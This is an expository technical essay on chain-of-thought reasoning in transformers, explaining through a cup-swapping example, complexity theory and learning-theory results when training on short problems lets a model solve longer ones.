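# Chain-of-Thought as Repetition of an Easy Step: When Training on Short Problems Carries Over to Long Ones

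## Background: transformers, written steps and harder problems

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. The method spread after 2021, at first through work on arithmetic and program execution. According to Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, developers now train models to produce such chains by default. Part of the interest in the method comes from the hope that models trained on short problems will be able to solve long ones. A long problem is often one small step repeated many times. A model that writes down the result of each step and reads it back might need to learn only that step, and short problems might be enough to learn it from. Whether this works depends on how these models compute.

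### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. English tokens are mostly whole words, but words in other languages split into more pieces. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers, and everything after that is arithmetic on vectors.

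Most large language models are transformers, a network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* for machine translation. A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which takes in and outputs one vector per token. As the vectors pass through the stack, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each one.

It works like a soft lookup. From the vector at each position the layer computes three others: a query, which acts as a search term, a key, which acts as a label, and a value, which is the content that a search brings back. The layer multiplies the query at position *i* with the key at every position *j* up to and including *i*, which gives one score per pair. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

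$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately, and the results go to the next layer. The original transformer had two stacks of six layers. Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft of *Speech and Language Processing* gives a range of 12 to 96 layers or more for language models.

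A forward pass is one run through all the layers. The final layer's vector at the last position determines the probabilities for the next token, so each pass produces one token.

A transformer layer processes all positions in a text at the same time. Vaswani and colleagues designed it this way because earlier recurrent networks carried a state from token to token, so a text of *n* tokens took *n* sequential operations and left graphics hardware, which is good at parallel work, idle much of the time. Self-attention reduced this to a constant number of sequential operations per layer. However, a position can't use what another position is computing in the same layer; only the next layer can use that result. An operation that needs the result of another must therefore happen in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how many dependent operations the model can do in one pass.

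Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under one of them, and someone calls out swaps: cups 2 and 4, then cups 4 and 5, then cups 1 and 5. The obvious way to find the ball is to follow the swaps in order, and each one needs the ball's position after the one before. A model that must answer in one pass has the same number of layers for three swaps as for three thousand. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that when a transformer answers directly, its depth limits the number of serial computations it can perform.

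Some problems that people solve step by step don't need steps, though. For example, to tell whether a coin is still heads up after a series of people have each flipped it or left it alone, you can follow it from person to person, or you can count all the flips at once and check whether the number is even. Li and colleagues report that a single layer is enough for this in practice. It is harder to find such a shortcut for the cups. A network could merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so handle more swaps with the same number of layers. But as far as anyone knows, no scheme handles every length with a fixed number of layers.

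### Writing a token and reading it back

Text generation is a loop. Given "So long and thanks for", the model returns a set of probabilities, and the program that runs it picks a token, say "all". It appends "all" to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, which might give "the". Generation of this kind, where each token becomes input for later passes, is autoregressive. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write it as a recursion. Let $f$ be the function from a text to its next token, and let the dot stand for joining two strings. Then

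$$f^0(x) = x, \qquad f^{k+1}(x) = f^k(x) \cdot f(f^k(x))$$

and $f^k(x)$ is the input together with the first *k* tokens that the model has written.

Only the appended token carries information from the top of the stack back to the bottom. Later passes can also attend to vectors computed at earlier positions, but a vector from layer 10 feeds layer 11, never layer 1. A chain of operations that runs through these vectors must therefore end at the last layer. Writing a token lets the computation continue from the first layer. This is why Merrill and Sabharwal describe each intermediate token as a kind of recurrent state, replacing the recurrence that the transformer dropped. According to Li and colleagues, writing *T* steps raises the limit on serial computation from the depth of the network to *T*.

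In the cup game, the model can write the ball's position after every swap. Each pass then only has to find the last written position and the next swap, and work out the new position. With five positions and ten possible pairs of cups, this step has fifty possible cases. A game of three thousand swaps takes more passes than a game of three, but the calculation in each pass stays the same length, though the model has to find the right swap in a longer list.

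### Training on traces and prompting for them

Two papers made written steps a standard technique. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained transformers to write into what they called a scratchpad. Their diagnosis was the one above: a model that must answer in one pass has a fixed amount of computation and cannot spend more of it on a harder problem. For the sum 29 + 57, the text that the model learned to produce ran like this:

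```
2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0
2 + 5 , 6 C: 1
, 8 6 C: 0
0 8 6
```

The letter C marks the carry. After the first column, the line holds the digits still to add, the result so far (6) and a carry of 1. The next line depends only on these. With such scratchpads, the models did better on addition, polynomials and, given enough training data, tracing Python programs. They also had some success with sums slightly longer than any they had trained on.

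Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the prompt without changing the model. They put eight worked examples, each with its reasoning written out, before a new question, and large enough models answered in the same style. At the time, this required around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and smaller models produced fluent text that made no sense.

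Training on traces changes the network's weights, so the model keeps what it learns. Someone has to supply the traces, which Wei and colleagues call costly when people must write them. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged. The worked examples are only more text for the model to attend to, and their effect ends with the conversation. Any skill the model shows must already come from earlier training on general text, and Jurafsky and Martin think the examples mostly show the task and the format. Prompting is therefore a less clear test of whether short problems teach long ones, since the earlier training may have included long ones too. A more recent method is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes its own traces, a program checks the results, and training makes the traces that ended in correct answers more likely. This method doesn't require anyone to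 write traces, but it also leaves their content unspecified.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the extra passes alone explained the gains. They prompted the models to write dots before the answer, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. The dots added tokens but no information, and the models did about as well as they did without written steps. Putting the reasoning after the answer did not help either. Both results fit the idea that the written text carries intermediate results forward. The pattern of gains fits it too, since the largest models more than doubled their scores on the GSM8K set of school word problems, while the gain on problems with a single operation was tiny or negative. Li and colleagues cite findings from other groups that worked examples containing wrong reasoning can still help. This is less of a problem for that idea than it seems,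 because the errors are in the examples, and the model still writes its own steps for the new question.

### More steps, or an unfamiliar step

A four-move game can be made harder by extending it to forty swaps, or by replacing one move with "reverse the whole row" when the model has only ever seen swaps. In the longer game, every step is still one of the fifty familiar cases. The reversal is not one of them. The model could build it from two swaps, 1 with 5 and 2 with 4, but only if something in training had connected the instruction with those swaps.

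The argument about repeating an easy step covers longer problems but not unfamiliar steps. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest definition of a problem's length. It describes a problem as an initial state and a series of changes to apply to it in order, with the final state as the answer. Length is the number of changes, however many words it takes to state them.

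The two difficulties can occur together. Starting from 1, four doublings give 16 and twenty give 1,048,576. The rule is the same at every step, but a model trained on four doublings has never doubled a six-digit number, and for a network that learned from examples, doing so may amount to a new step.

Easy-to-hard generalization is success on harder problems after training only on easier ones. Length generalization is the case where the harder problems need more steps than any in training. Much of the work on easy-to-hard generalization uses human ratings of difficulty, which do not separate length from unfamiliarity. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), for example, compares third-grade questions with college ones, and college students know things that third-graders have not learned. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) includes an experiment on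 chess puzzles, sorted by an Elo rating that measures how hard people find them. Models trained on easy puzzles did well on easy puzzles but fell short on hard ones. The Elo rating does not show whether the hard puzzles needed longer calculation or ideas that the easy ones lacked. The paper also warns that puzzles easy for people can be hard for models, and vice versa.

Learning from easy problems is useful because supervision, the answers or judgements that people give a model to learn from, gets worse as problems get harder. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* cites evidence that people with or studying for doctorates can be wrong up to 40% of the time on some physics problems with objective answers. Labels for hard problems also take longer to produce and so cost more. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) therefore studies how a strong model does on hard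 tasks when people can supervise it reliably only on easy ones. The labels in this set-up are correct but cover only easy tasks, whereas in weak-to-strong generalization a weaker model labels the hard tasks and gets some wrong. If the hard problems are only longer, a supervisor who can check one step on short problems may already have checked everything the model needs to learn.

### Teacher forcing and free-running generation

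Jurafsky and Martin compare training a language model to a guessing game that Claude Shannon used around 1950. One player guesses a hidden text piece by piece, and the other corrects each wrong guess, so every new guess follows correct text. Language models train the same way, using a method called teacher forcing. At each position, the model predicts the next token from the correct preceding text, regardless of its own earlier predictions. Because the whole correct text is available in advance, a transformer can train on every position at once.

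In use, the model has no correct text to continue from, so it continues from its own output, which is called free-running generation. Nye and colleagues trained their models on problems with correct scratchpads, then tested them on problems alone, so the models had to continue from scratchpad text they had written themselves.

In the earlier cup example, the ball starts under cup 2 and the swaps are 2 and 4, 4 and 5, then 1 and 5, so the correct trace is 4, 5, 1. Suppose the model gets the first swap wrong and writes 3. Under teacher forcing, it still makes its next prediction from the true position, 4, and correctly gives 5, then 1, scoring two steps out of three. In free-running generation, it continues from its own 3. Neither remaining swap involves cup 3, so it writes 3 twice more. Both of those steps follow correctly from the one before, but the final answer is wrong.

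This error is mild because correct traces also include the ball under cup 3, so the model was trained to continue from there. When the task is adding numbers or tracing a program, an error can produce a line that no correct trace would contain, such as one with a missing digit. Training on correct traces gives the model no example of how to continue from such a line.

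## The argument and its six premises

The argument that short problems can teach long ones is a reduction: it replaces the task of learning to solve instances of every length with the task of learning one step. Let $s_0$ be the starting state and $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the pieces of input in order, and let $f$ now stand for the step function, which takes the current state and the next piece of input and returns the next state. Then

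$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t) \quad \text{for } t = 1, \dots, T, \qquad \text{answer} = r(s_T)$$

where $r$ reads the answer off the final state. The number of steps, $T$, determines how often to apply $f$ but plays no part in $f$ itself.

The idea is older than large language models. Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, trained a small recurrent network to add and sort by calling subprograms. Their addition program added one column of digits and then called itself on the rest. Each call wiped the network's internal memory, so no call depended on how many columns had come before it. A call could face only a few different situations, so Cai and colleagues could test the trained network on a finite set of them and prove it correct for inputs of any length.

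When a transformer writes a trace, the earlier text is not erased, so the model has to find the current state and the next piece of input in the whole text so far. Xiao and Liu (2024), in *A Theory for Length Generalization in Learning to Reason*, divide each written step into three parts: finding the elements the step needs, applying the rule $f$ to them, and putting the result back into the text.

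### Five cups and 1,200 cases

In the earlier cup game the model followed one ball. Suppose it must now keep track of all five cups, labelled A to E. They can stand in 120 different orders, and there are 10 ways to choose two places to swap, so $f$ has 120 × 10 = 1,200 cases. This is a trace of five swaps, with the numbers standing for places in the row:

```
start       A B C D E
swap 2 4    A D C B E
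swap 4 5    A D C E B
swap 1 5    B D C E A
swap 2 3    B C D E A
swap 1 4    E C D B A
```

To write B D C E A, the model needs only the order above it, A D C E B, and the swap of places 1 and 5. How the cups got into that order doesn't matter.

A model that answered directly would have to learn which final order goes with which sequence of swaps. There are $10^L$ sequences of length $L$, or 100,000 for five swaps and $10^{20}$ for twenty. The step function has 1,200 cases at either length. Each five-swap trace works through five of them, so if the games start from random orders, roughly two thousand traces are enough to cover every case.

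Researchers call tasks of this kind state tracking. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) write them as a chain of states from $y_0$ to $y_L$, in which each action changes the state. Permutations of five objects are a standard choice because they seem to allow no single-pass shortcut.

### What the shared step saves

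Learning theory gives some support to the claim that the model has to learn only $f$. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) compare two kinds of learner. One uses the same next-token function at every step, as a transformer does, because its weights don't change between passes. The other has a separate function for each of the $T$ steps, and the number of training examples it needs grows linearly with $T$. They proved that, for the shared function, training on complete traces makes this number grow at most logarithmically with $T$.

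Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, then removed the logarithm. To bring the error rate down to $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$, a learner needs no more than

$$\frac{c}{\epsilon}\left(\log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

traces. The constant $c$ depends on how varied the family of candidate functions is (its VC dimension must be finite) and is the same for every $T$. A long trace costs no more examples than a short one because it contains more worked examples of the same function. If training shows only the final answers, the number needed can grow as fast as $T$.

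In both papers, though, the test problems have the same length as the training problems and come from the same distribution. The theorems show that long traces are no harder to learn from, but not that short traces are enough.

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, come closer to the reduction. Their learner trains on single steps and never on a complete trace of the target task. If each step writes $k$ tokens, the expected loss on the final answer satisfies

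$$R_{\text{task}} \le C k \sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i$$

where $R_i$ is the expected loss at step $i$ when the model starts from the correct state, and $C$ depends only on the loss function. So the long problem has no difficulty of its own beyond that of its steps. But the theorem measures $R_i$ on the states that the long problem actually produces. When the training steps come from elsewhere, the bound gains a further term for each step, which grows with the mismatch. It also takes for granted that the text contains everything the next step needs and that someone has fixed $T$ in advance.

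### The premises

For a transformer that writes a trace, the reduction depends on six premises. After each premise comes a case where it fails but the other five could still hold.

1. One forward pass can compute $f$. If each line of the trace had to give the order of the cups after another thousand swaps, a single step would be as hard as a long game.
2. Given that a pass can compute $f$, training finds it and not a shortcut that fits the training traces equally well. If every training game happened to end with the cups back in their starting order, a model could learn to write A B C D E on the last line without applying the last swap.
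3. The trace holds the whole state, and the model can find it again. A model can know exactly what a swap does and still lose its place in a list of three thousand, so that it applies one of them twice.
4. The steps of hard instances resemble those seen in training. Two-swap games from a single starting order contain fewer than half of the 120 orders, and a long game soon reaches the others.
5. Errors stay rare or get corrected. A model that gets 999 steps in a thousand right, and never corrects a mistake, will finish a game of three thousand swaps without an error about one time in twenty.
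6. The model continues for as many steps as the problem needs and then stops. After training on five-swap games, it might write five correct lines of a forty-swap game and give the fifth as its answer.

High scores on short problems are weak evidence for the second premise. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to tell whether a path connected two points in a random network of 24 points and 24 links, without writing out its steps. It was right more than 80% of the time, although the connected points were up to four links apart. But further tests suggested that it was often guessing from how many links each point had instead of following the path.

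A training set with all 1,200 cases would not be enough to settle both the second premise and the fourth. Xiao and Liu do prove that a learner can get $f$ exactly right if $f$ has finitely many cases and all of them appear in training. If even one case is missing, some function fits all the training data and gets every missing case wrong, though a real network might not learn that function. Even with complete coverage, a network could learn a shortcut, because a trace contains other cues, such as the line number. Some step functions also have infinitely many possible inputs, so training can't cover them all. *Conditions for Length Generalization in Learning Reasoning Skills* (2023) uses the arctangent, which takes any real number as input, to show that a learned step can then go wrong.

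Under the third premise, the trace must contain more than the latest result, because the model also has to know what to do next. Liang and colleagues trained a model to apply operations such as reversing or rotating to a string of symbols. Each line of the trace repeated the current string and the remaining operations. When they left this information out, average accuracy fell from 85% to 68% on seven-step problems, but by only about one point on three-step problems.

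Counting is simple enough for all six premises to hold, at least over a limited range. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to count from one number to another. It can do this by repeating a short program that reads the last number written, writes an end marker if that number is the target, and otherwise writes the next number. The last number and the target make up the state, adding one is the step, and the comparison with the target is the rule for stopping. The training sequences had at most 50 numbers, yet the model counted through sequences of 100 almost perfectly. The start and end points ranged from 0 to 155, so the short sequences together covered the single steps of the long ones. If every training sequence had started at 0, none would have gone far past 50, and the fourth premise would have failed.

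### Subproblems, recall and search

A model can also get from easy problems to hard ones by splitting a problem into subproblems of different kinds, by recalling a solution it has memorised, or by searching for a plan that nobody has given it. These methods rely on different premises.

| Premise | Different subproblems | Recall | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One pass can compute the step | Yes, for each kind of subproblem | No, a lookup is enough | Yes, for the effect of a move |
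| 2. Training finds the step | Yes, for each kind | No | Yes, for the effect of a move |
| 3. The text holds the state | Yes, as earlier answers | No | Yes, with a record of what the model has tried |
| 4. Steps are familiar | Yes | No, but the whole problem must be | Yes |
| 5. Errors are rare or corrected | Yes, usually over fewer steps | Only in copying out the solution | Yes, though a check can reject a bad plan |
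| 6. The model continues and stops | The list of subproblems settles it | The memorised text includes its end | Yes, with no length known in advance |
| Also needed | A correct way to split the problem | The same problem in training | A way to choose moves |

The best-known method of splitting a problem is least-to-most prompting, which Zhou, Schärli and colleagues introduced in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). The model first lists simpler subproblems and then solves them in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next. In one example, Elsa has five apples, Anna has two more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. The model first finds how many Anna has, and then how many they have together. The model has to work out these subproblems itself, whereas in the cup game it is given the list of swaps.

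Splitting a hard problem into steps can make it much easier to learn. *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable* (Yang, Li and Wipf, 2025) shows that when a learner has a separate function for each step, the whole task is only as hard to learn as its hardest step. Splitting can also let a model combine steps in new ways. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a model trained only on single-digit products, multiplication by 10 and addition, which could work out 4 × 23 as 4 × 2 × 10 plus 4 × 3. However, if every step has its own function, a problem with one more step needs one more function, which the learner can't get from training on shorter problems.

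The boundary isn't sharp. Several kinds of step can become one function if the name of the operation is part of its input, which is how Liang and colleagues treated their string operations. Least-to-most prompting also sometimes amounts to repeating one step. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of a list of words, so that "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". The prompt showed "think, machine" giving "ke", then added one letter to that answer to get "keg". With this prompt, the model was right on 74% of lists of 12 words. With a chain-of-thought prompt that used the same two example lists but worked out the second from scratch, it was right on 32%. Most errors under least-to-most prompting came from dropping or adding a letter, so they fall under the fifth premise.

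Recalling answers gets harder as problems get longer. A large network could perhaps memorise the results of all 100,000 five-swap sequences, but not those of all twenty-swap sequences, so tests on problems longer than any in training are more informative than tests at the trained length. The step function, however, has only 1,200 cases, and a memorised table of them would be enough for the reduction, even if the model had no general idea of what a swap is. So showing that a model has memorised its steps doesn't show that it fails to compute the answer.

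For search, suppose the cups start out scrambled and the model must put them back in order without a list of swaps. The same $f$ gives the result of any swap the model tries, but the model also needs a way to choose the swaps. In this game it can follow a simple rule of swapping A into the first place, then B into the second, and so on. The next swap then depends only on the current order, so the search becomes repetition again. In a puzzle with no known rule of this kind, the model has to try moves and back out of dead ends, and getting better at $f$ doesn't help it choose which moves to try. Liang and colleagues leave this kind of search outside their theory.

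## What a single pass cannot compute, and what written steps add

The first premise is that one forward pass can compute the step function $f$. But a model needs a trace only if one pass cannot compute the whole answer. Complexity theory helps with both points because a forward pass works much like a circuit with a fixed number of layers.

### Circuits of constant depth

A Boolean circuit sends bits through AND, OR and NOT gates, without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the circuit takes with enough processors. Theorists sort problems by how size and depth must grow with the input length $n$. Four classes matter here, and in the first three, size may grow no faster than a fixed power of $n$.

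- AC$^0$ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve when AND and OR gates may have any number of inputs.
- TC$^0$ adds majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. With these a circuit can count.
- NC$^1$ allows each gate only two inputs but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of $n$.
- P contains everything that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$, even if every operation depends on the one before.

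Each class contains the previous one. The coin problem, where the answer depends on whether the number of flips is even, is in TC$^0$ but not in AC$^0$, so those two differ. Nobody has proved that TC$^0$ and NC$^1$ differ, though most theorists think they do.

A transformer that answers directly can solve only problems in TC$^0$, because majority gates can do the arithmetic inside a layer in constant depth and the number of layers doesn't change with the input. The proof, in Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), assumes that for an input of length $n$ the network stores each number in a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, just enough to tell one position from another. The paper attributes the limit to the parallel design that makes transformers practical to train at scale, and suggests that other equally scalable networks probably have similar limits. *Transformers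 in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extended the bound to levels of precision far beyond practical use, so storing more digits would not remove it.

Real hardware uses a fixed number of bits and rounds after every addition. Li and colleagues proved that this lowers the limit on what a single pass can compute to AC$^0$, so the network can't count once the input is long enough. For example, Llama 2's 16-bit format has no number between 256 and 258, so the model can't spread its attention evenly over 257 tokens. A single layer still solved the coin problem in their experiments, because the bound only takes effect on long inputs and 16 bits were precise enough at the lengths they tried.

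All these bounds describe what happens as $n$ grows, so they don't give the length at which a particular model fails. Merging neighbouring swaps in pairs reduces three thousand swaps to one in only twelve rounds, and large models have more than twelve layers. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) proves that a transformer can handle any task with a finite set of states in one pass if its depth and width grow with the logarithm of the length. The theory therefore doesn't rule out a deep model that plays a game of three thousand swaps without writing anything down, but it does rule out a model of fixed depth that can do this for games of every length.

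### Why five cups are hard

That claim about the cup game rests on David Barrington's 1986 theorem that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC$^1$. For every such problem, an AC$^0$ circuit can translate the input into a sequence of permutations that returns the five objects to their starting order exactly when the answer is no.

The idea of the proof fits the cups well. Let $\sigma$ be a rearrangement that moves every cup, and perform it if some statement $x$ is true and leave it out if $x$ is false. Let $\tau$ do the same for a statement $y$. To compute "$x$ and $y$", perform $\sigma$, then $\tau$, then undo $\sigma$, then undo $\tau$. If $x$ is false, $\sigma$ and its undoing both drop out, and what remains is $\tau$ followed by its own reversal. The cups end where they began. The same happens if $y$ is false. If both are true, a suitable pair of rearrangements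 doesn't cancel:

$$\sigma: 1 \to 2 \to 3 \to 4 \to 5 \to 1, \qquad \tau: 1 \to 3 \to 5 \to 4 \to 2 \to 1$$

Here $1 \to 2$ means that the cup in place 1 goes to place 2. The four moves together give $1 \to 3 \to 2 \to 5 \to 4 \to 1$, which again moves every cup in one cycle. If we rename the places, we can use this result as the input to another AND. A NOT needs only a fixed rearrangement at the end, and AND and NOT are enough to build any circuit. Each level of gates makes the sequence four times as long. A circuit in NC$^1$ has about $c \log_2 n$ levels for some constant $c$, so the sequence has about $4^{c \log_2 n} = n^{2c}$ moves, a fixed power of $n$.

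This fails with four cups or fewer, because three nested levels of doing and undoing always return them to their starting order, whatever the rearrangements. Li and colleagues cite a proof that constant-depth transformers can track permutations of this more limited kind.

Any rearrangement of five cups can be made with at most four swaps, so the swap game is as hard as the general problem. Following one ball is no easier, because a cycle through all five places always moves the ball. If a transformer of constant depth could solve either game at every length, TC$^0$ would contain NC$^1$.

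Someone might still prove that TC$^0$ and NC$^1$ are equal, and the argument would then no longer show that the cup game needs a trace for networks with logarithmic precision. It would still hold at constant precision, because composing permutations of five objects is known to lie outside AC$^0$. Written steps would also still add power as long as TC$^0$ is smaller than P, which is a weaker assumption than TC$^0$ being smaller than NC$^1$.

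### What different numbers of steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal measured what a transformer gains from writing $t(n)$ tokens before its answer. They compared it with a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes one at a time:

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

The left side means that $t(n)$ written tokens are enough to imitate $t(n)$ steps of a Turing machine. The right side means that a machine with about $t(n)$ cells of memory can imitate the transformer, because it only has to store the text between passes. A separate bound limits the time this takes to roughly $t(n)^2 + n^2$.

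| Tokens written | What they are enough for | What they cannot exceed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Some problems in TC$^0$ | TC$^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | No known problem beyond those of a single pass | Problems that need only logarithmic memory |
| About $n$ | Every task with a fixed number of states, such as the cup game | Problems that need memory proportional to $n$ |
| About $n^2$ | Finding whether a directed network has a path between two points | Problems that take roughly $n^4$ time |
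| Any fixed power of $n$ | Everything in P | P |

Li and colleagues explain why a logarithmic trace, which would have about twelve tokens for three thousand swaps, adds so little. If each of $T$ tokens has two possible values, there are $2^T$ possible traces. When $T$ is $\log_2 n$, there are only $n$ traces, so a circuit can try all of them at once and keep the one in which every token follows from the input and the tokens before it.

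These results hold for somewhat idealised networks. To show which problems written steps are enough to solve, Merrill and Sabharwal assume logarithmic precision and a form of attention that divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest. They also let each layer normalise part of a vector separately, which standard transformers don't do. With these assumptions, their construction gives one network for inputs of every length.

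Li and colleagues show that, with constant precision and vectors whose length grows in proportion to $\log n$, $T$ written steps are enough to solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ gates can solve. Each step computes one gate. Attention fetches the values of the gate's two inputs, the feed-forward network computes the gate's output, and the model writes that output as the next token. The circuit can therefore have any depth, as long as it has no more than $T$ gates.

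Li and colleagues store the circuit's wiring in the position vectors, where the vector for each place in the text specifies the next gate and its two inputs. A longer input needs a different circuit, and so a different network. For example, a network with wiring for five swaps has none for the fortieth. Their theorem is strong evidence that written steps supply serial computation, but it therefore has little bearing on whether training on short problems carries over to long ones. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction is closer to what the reduction needs, because the same weights carry out every step.

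Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved a similar pair of results for school mathematics. To avoid fractions and very large numbers, they worked with remainders after division by a prime. With the prime 7, a trace for an arithmetic expression might be

$$(2 + 3) \times 4 - 1 = 5 \times 4 - 1 = 6 - 1 = 5$$

because 20 leaves the remainder 6. Each expression carries out one operation and copies the rest. If TC$^0$ and NC$^1$ differ, then for any fixed depth, and any width that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length, some expressions are too long for the network to evaluate directly. With the trace, five layers of constant width are enough at every length. For systems of linear equations, four layers are enough. The obstacle is that the operations depend on each other, not that there are so many of them. In the proofs with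 a trace, however, the sizes of the weights may grow with the length of the problem, so here too the network for long expressions need not be the one for short ones.

### One step of the cup game, layer by layer

Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer can carry out any process with a fixed number of states. In the game with five labelled cups, suppose each of the 120 orders and each swap has its own token, and the text opens with a start marker. The model has read the list of swaps and written the order after the second swap, A D C E B. It now has to find the third swap and apply it.

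The last order is easy to find because it is the token that the current pass has just read. The third swap is harder to find because the model must first determine that the third is next. One attention head spreads its weight evenly over the start marker and the orders written before the current one, averaging a value that is 1 at the marker and 0 elsewhere. There are three such tokens at this point, so the average is 1/3. Each token in the list of swaps averages over the text to its left in the same way, so the $j$-th swap gets the value $1/j$.

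The model then has to match 1/3 with 1/3. Multiplying the two numbers won't do, because 1/3 times 1 is more than 1/3 times 1/3, and the model would always fetch the first swap. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore turn each number into a vector of length one, using the layer's own normalisation:

$$\phi_k = \frac{(1/k,\ 1,\ -1/k,\ -1)}{\lVert (1/k,\ 1,\ -1/k,\ -1) \rVert}, \qquad \phi_k \cdot \phi_j = \frac{1 + kj}{\sqrt{(1 + k^2)(1 + j^2)}}$$

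The product is 1 when $k = j$ and less than 1 otherwise. The head attends to the position with the highest score and retrieves the third swap, which exchanges places 1 and 5.

The feed-forward network now has the order and the swap, and only needs to look up the result. One way to build the table is to give it a unit for each of the 1,200 cases. For order $s$ and swap $x$, the unit computes

$$h_{s,x} = \max(0,\ [\text{order is } s] + [\text{swap is } x] - 1)$$

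where each bracket is 1 if it is true and 0 if not. Only the unit for A D C E B and places 1 and 5 gives 1, and its outgoing weights select the token for B D C E A. The next pass reads that token, finds four tokens to average over instead of three, and fetches the fourth swap. Nothing in the weights refers to the number of swaps in the game.

So the first premise holds easily for the cups, but finding the right swap gets harder as the game grows. For the third and fourth swaps, the formula gives a product of about 0.997, which is easy to tell from 1. For swaps 3,000 and 3,001, the product falls short of 1 by about six parts in a quadrillion, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1. Brösamle and Eckstein criticise earlier constructions with logarithmic precision because rounding can break them at short context lengths, even with 32-bit numbers. Their version writes positions in binary, which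 keeps the scores well apart. They calculate that the common 16-bit format would then suffice for contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens, if depth and width grow with the logarithm of the context length.

They also tested which resource matters in practice by training small transformers to imitate a search procedure on Sudoku puzzles. With an ordinary trace, the models failed beyond a certain context length. Larger models worked at longer context lengths, but moving from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference.

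### Experiments on serial tasks

All the theorems about written steps show that suitable weights exist, but they don't establish that training finds them. Li and colleagues trained transformers of various depths on three tasks that should need serial work. The first was composing permutations of five objects. The second was iterated squaring, where the model repeatedly squares a number and keeps the remainder after division by a prime. Cryptographers rely on a version of this task because they know of no parallel method that beats doing the squarings one by one. The third was computing the output of a random Boolean circuit, a problem to which every other problem in P reduces.

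On the permutations, models without a trace mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing one number out of five. Models with a trace solved all three tasks once they had a small minimum number of layers, and one layer can be enough for iterated squaring. The trace helped shallow models most, as the theory predicts.

Traces also give a learner more information, which could explain the gap without serial computation. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a third group of models to predict, at each position in the input, the result up to that point, but did not let them read those results back. These models did better than models trained on answers alone, but on all three tasks they did worse than models that wrote out a trace. At least part of the gain therefore came from writing results down and reading them back.

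Li and colleagues trained a new model for each input length and tested it at that same length. They scored the traces under teacher forcing and counted a trace as correct only if the model predicted every token in it. The results confirm that models can learn a serial task from traces, but the experiment didn't test whether the learned step carries over to longer problems.

Feng and colleagues found much the same on arithmetic, linear equations and two standard algorithm problems. Direct answers were mostly less than 60% accurate, while models trained on enough example traces learned complete solutions. Their models also did well on somewhat longer inputs, though the extension in arithmetic was short. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) points out that it went from 15 numbers to 18.

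### How short a trace can be

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on how far a model can reduce the number of steps it writes to save computation. The proofs don't rely on any unproven conjecture. They apply to transformers with hard attention, where each head reads only the position with the highest score.

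In outline, the proof for the coin problem first fixes some input bits to values that attract the attention heads, so that each vector in the network depends on at most $c$ of the remaining bits, however long the input is. With $H$ heads, $L$ layers and $m$ written tokens, fixing about $cHLm$ more bits then determines the whole trace, including the answer. If $m$ grows more slowly than $n$, some bits are still free at the end. Flipping one of them changes the correct answer but not the model's answer. Therefore $m$ must grow in proportion to $n$.

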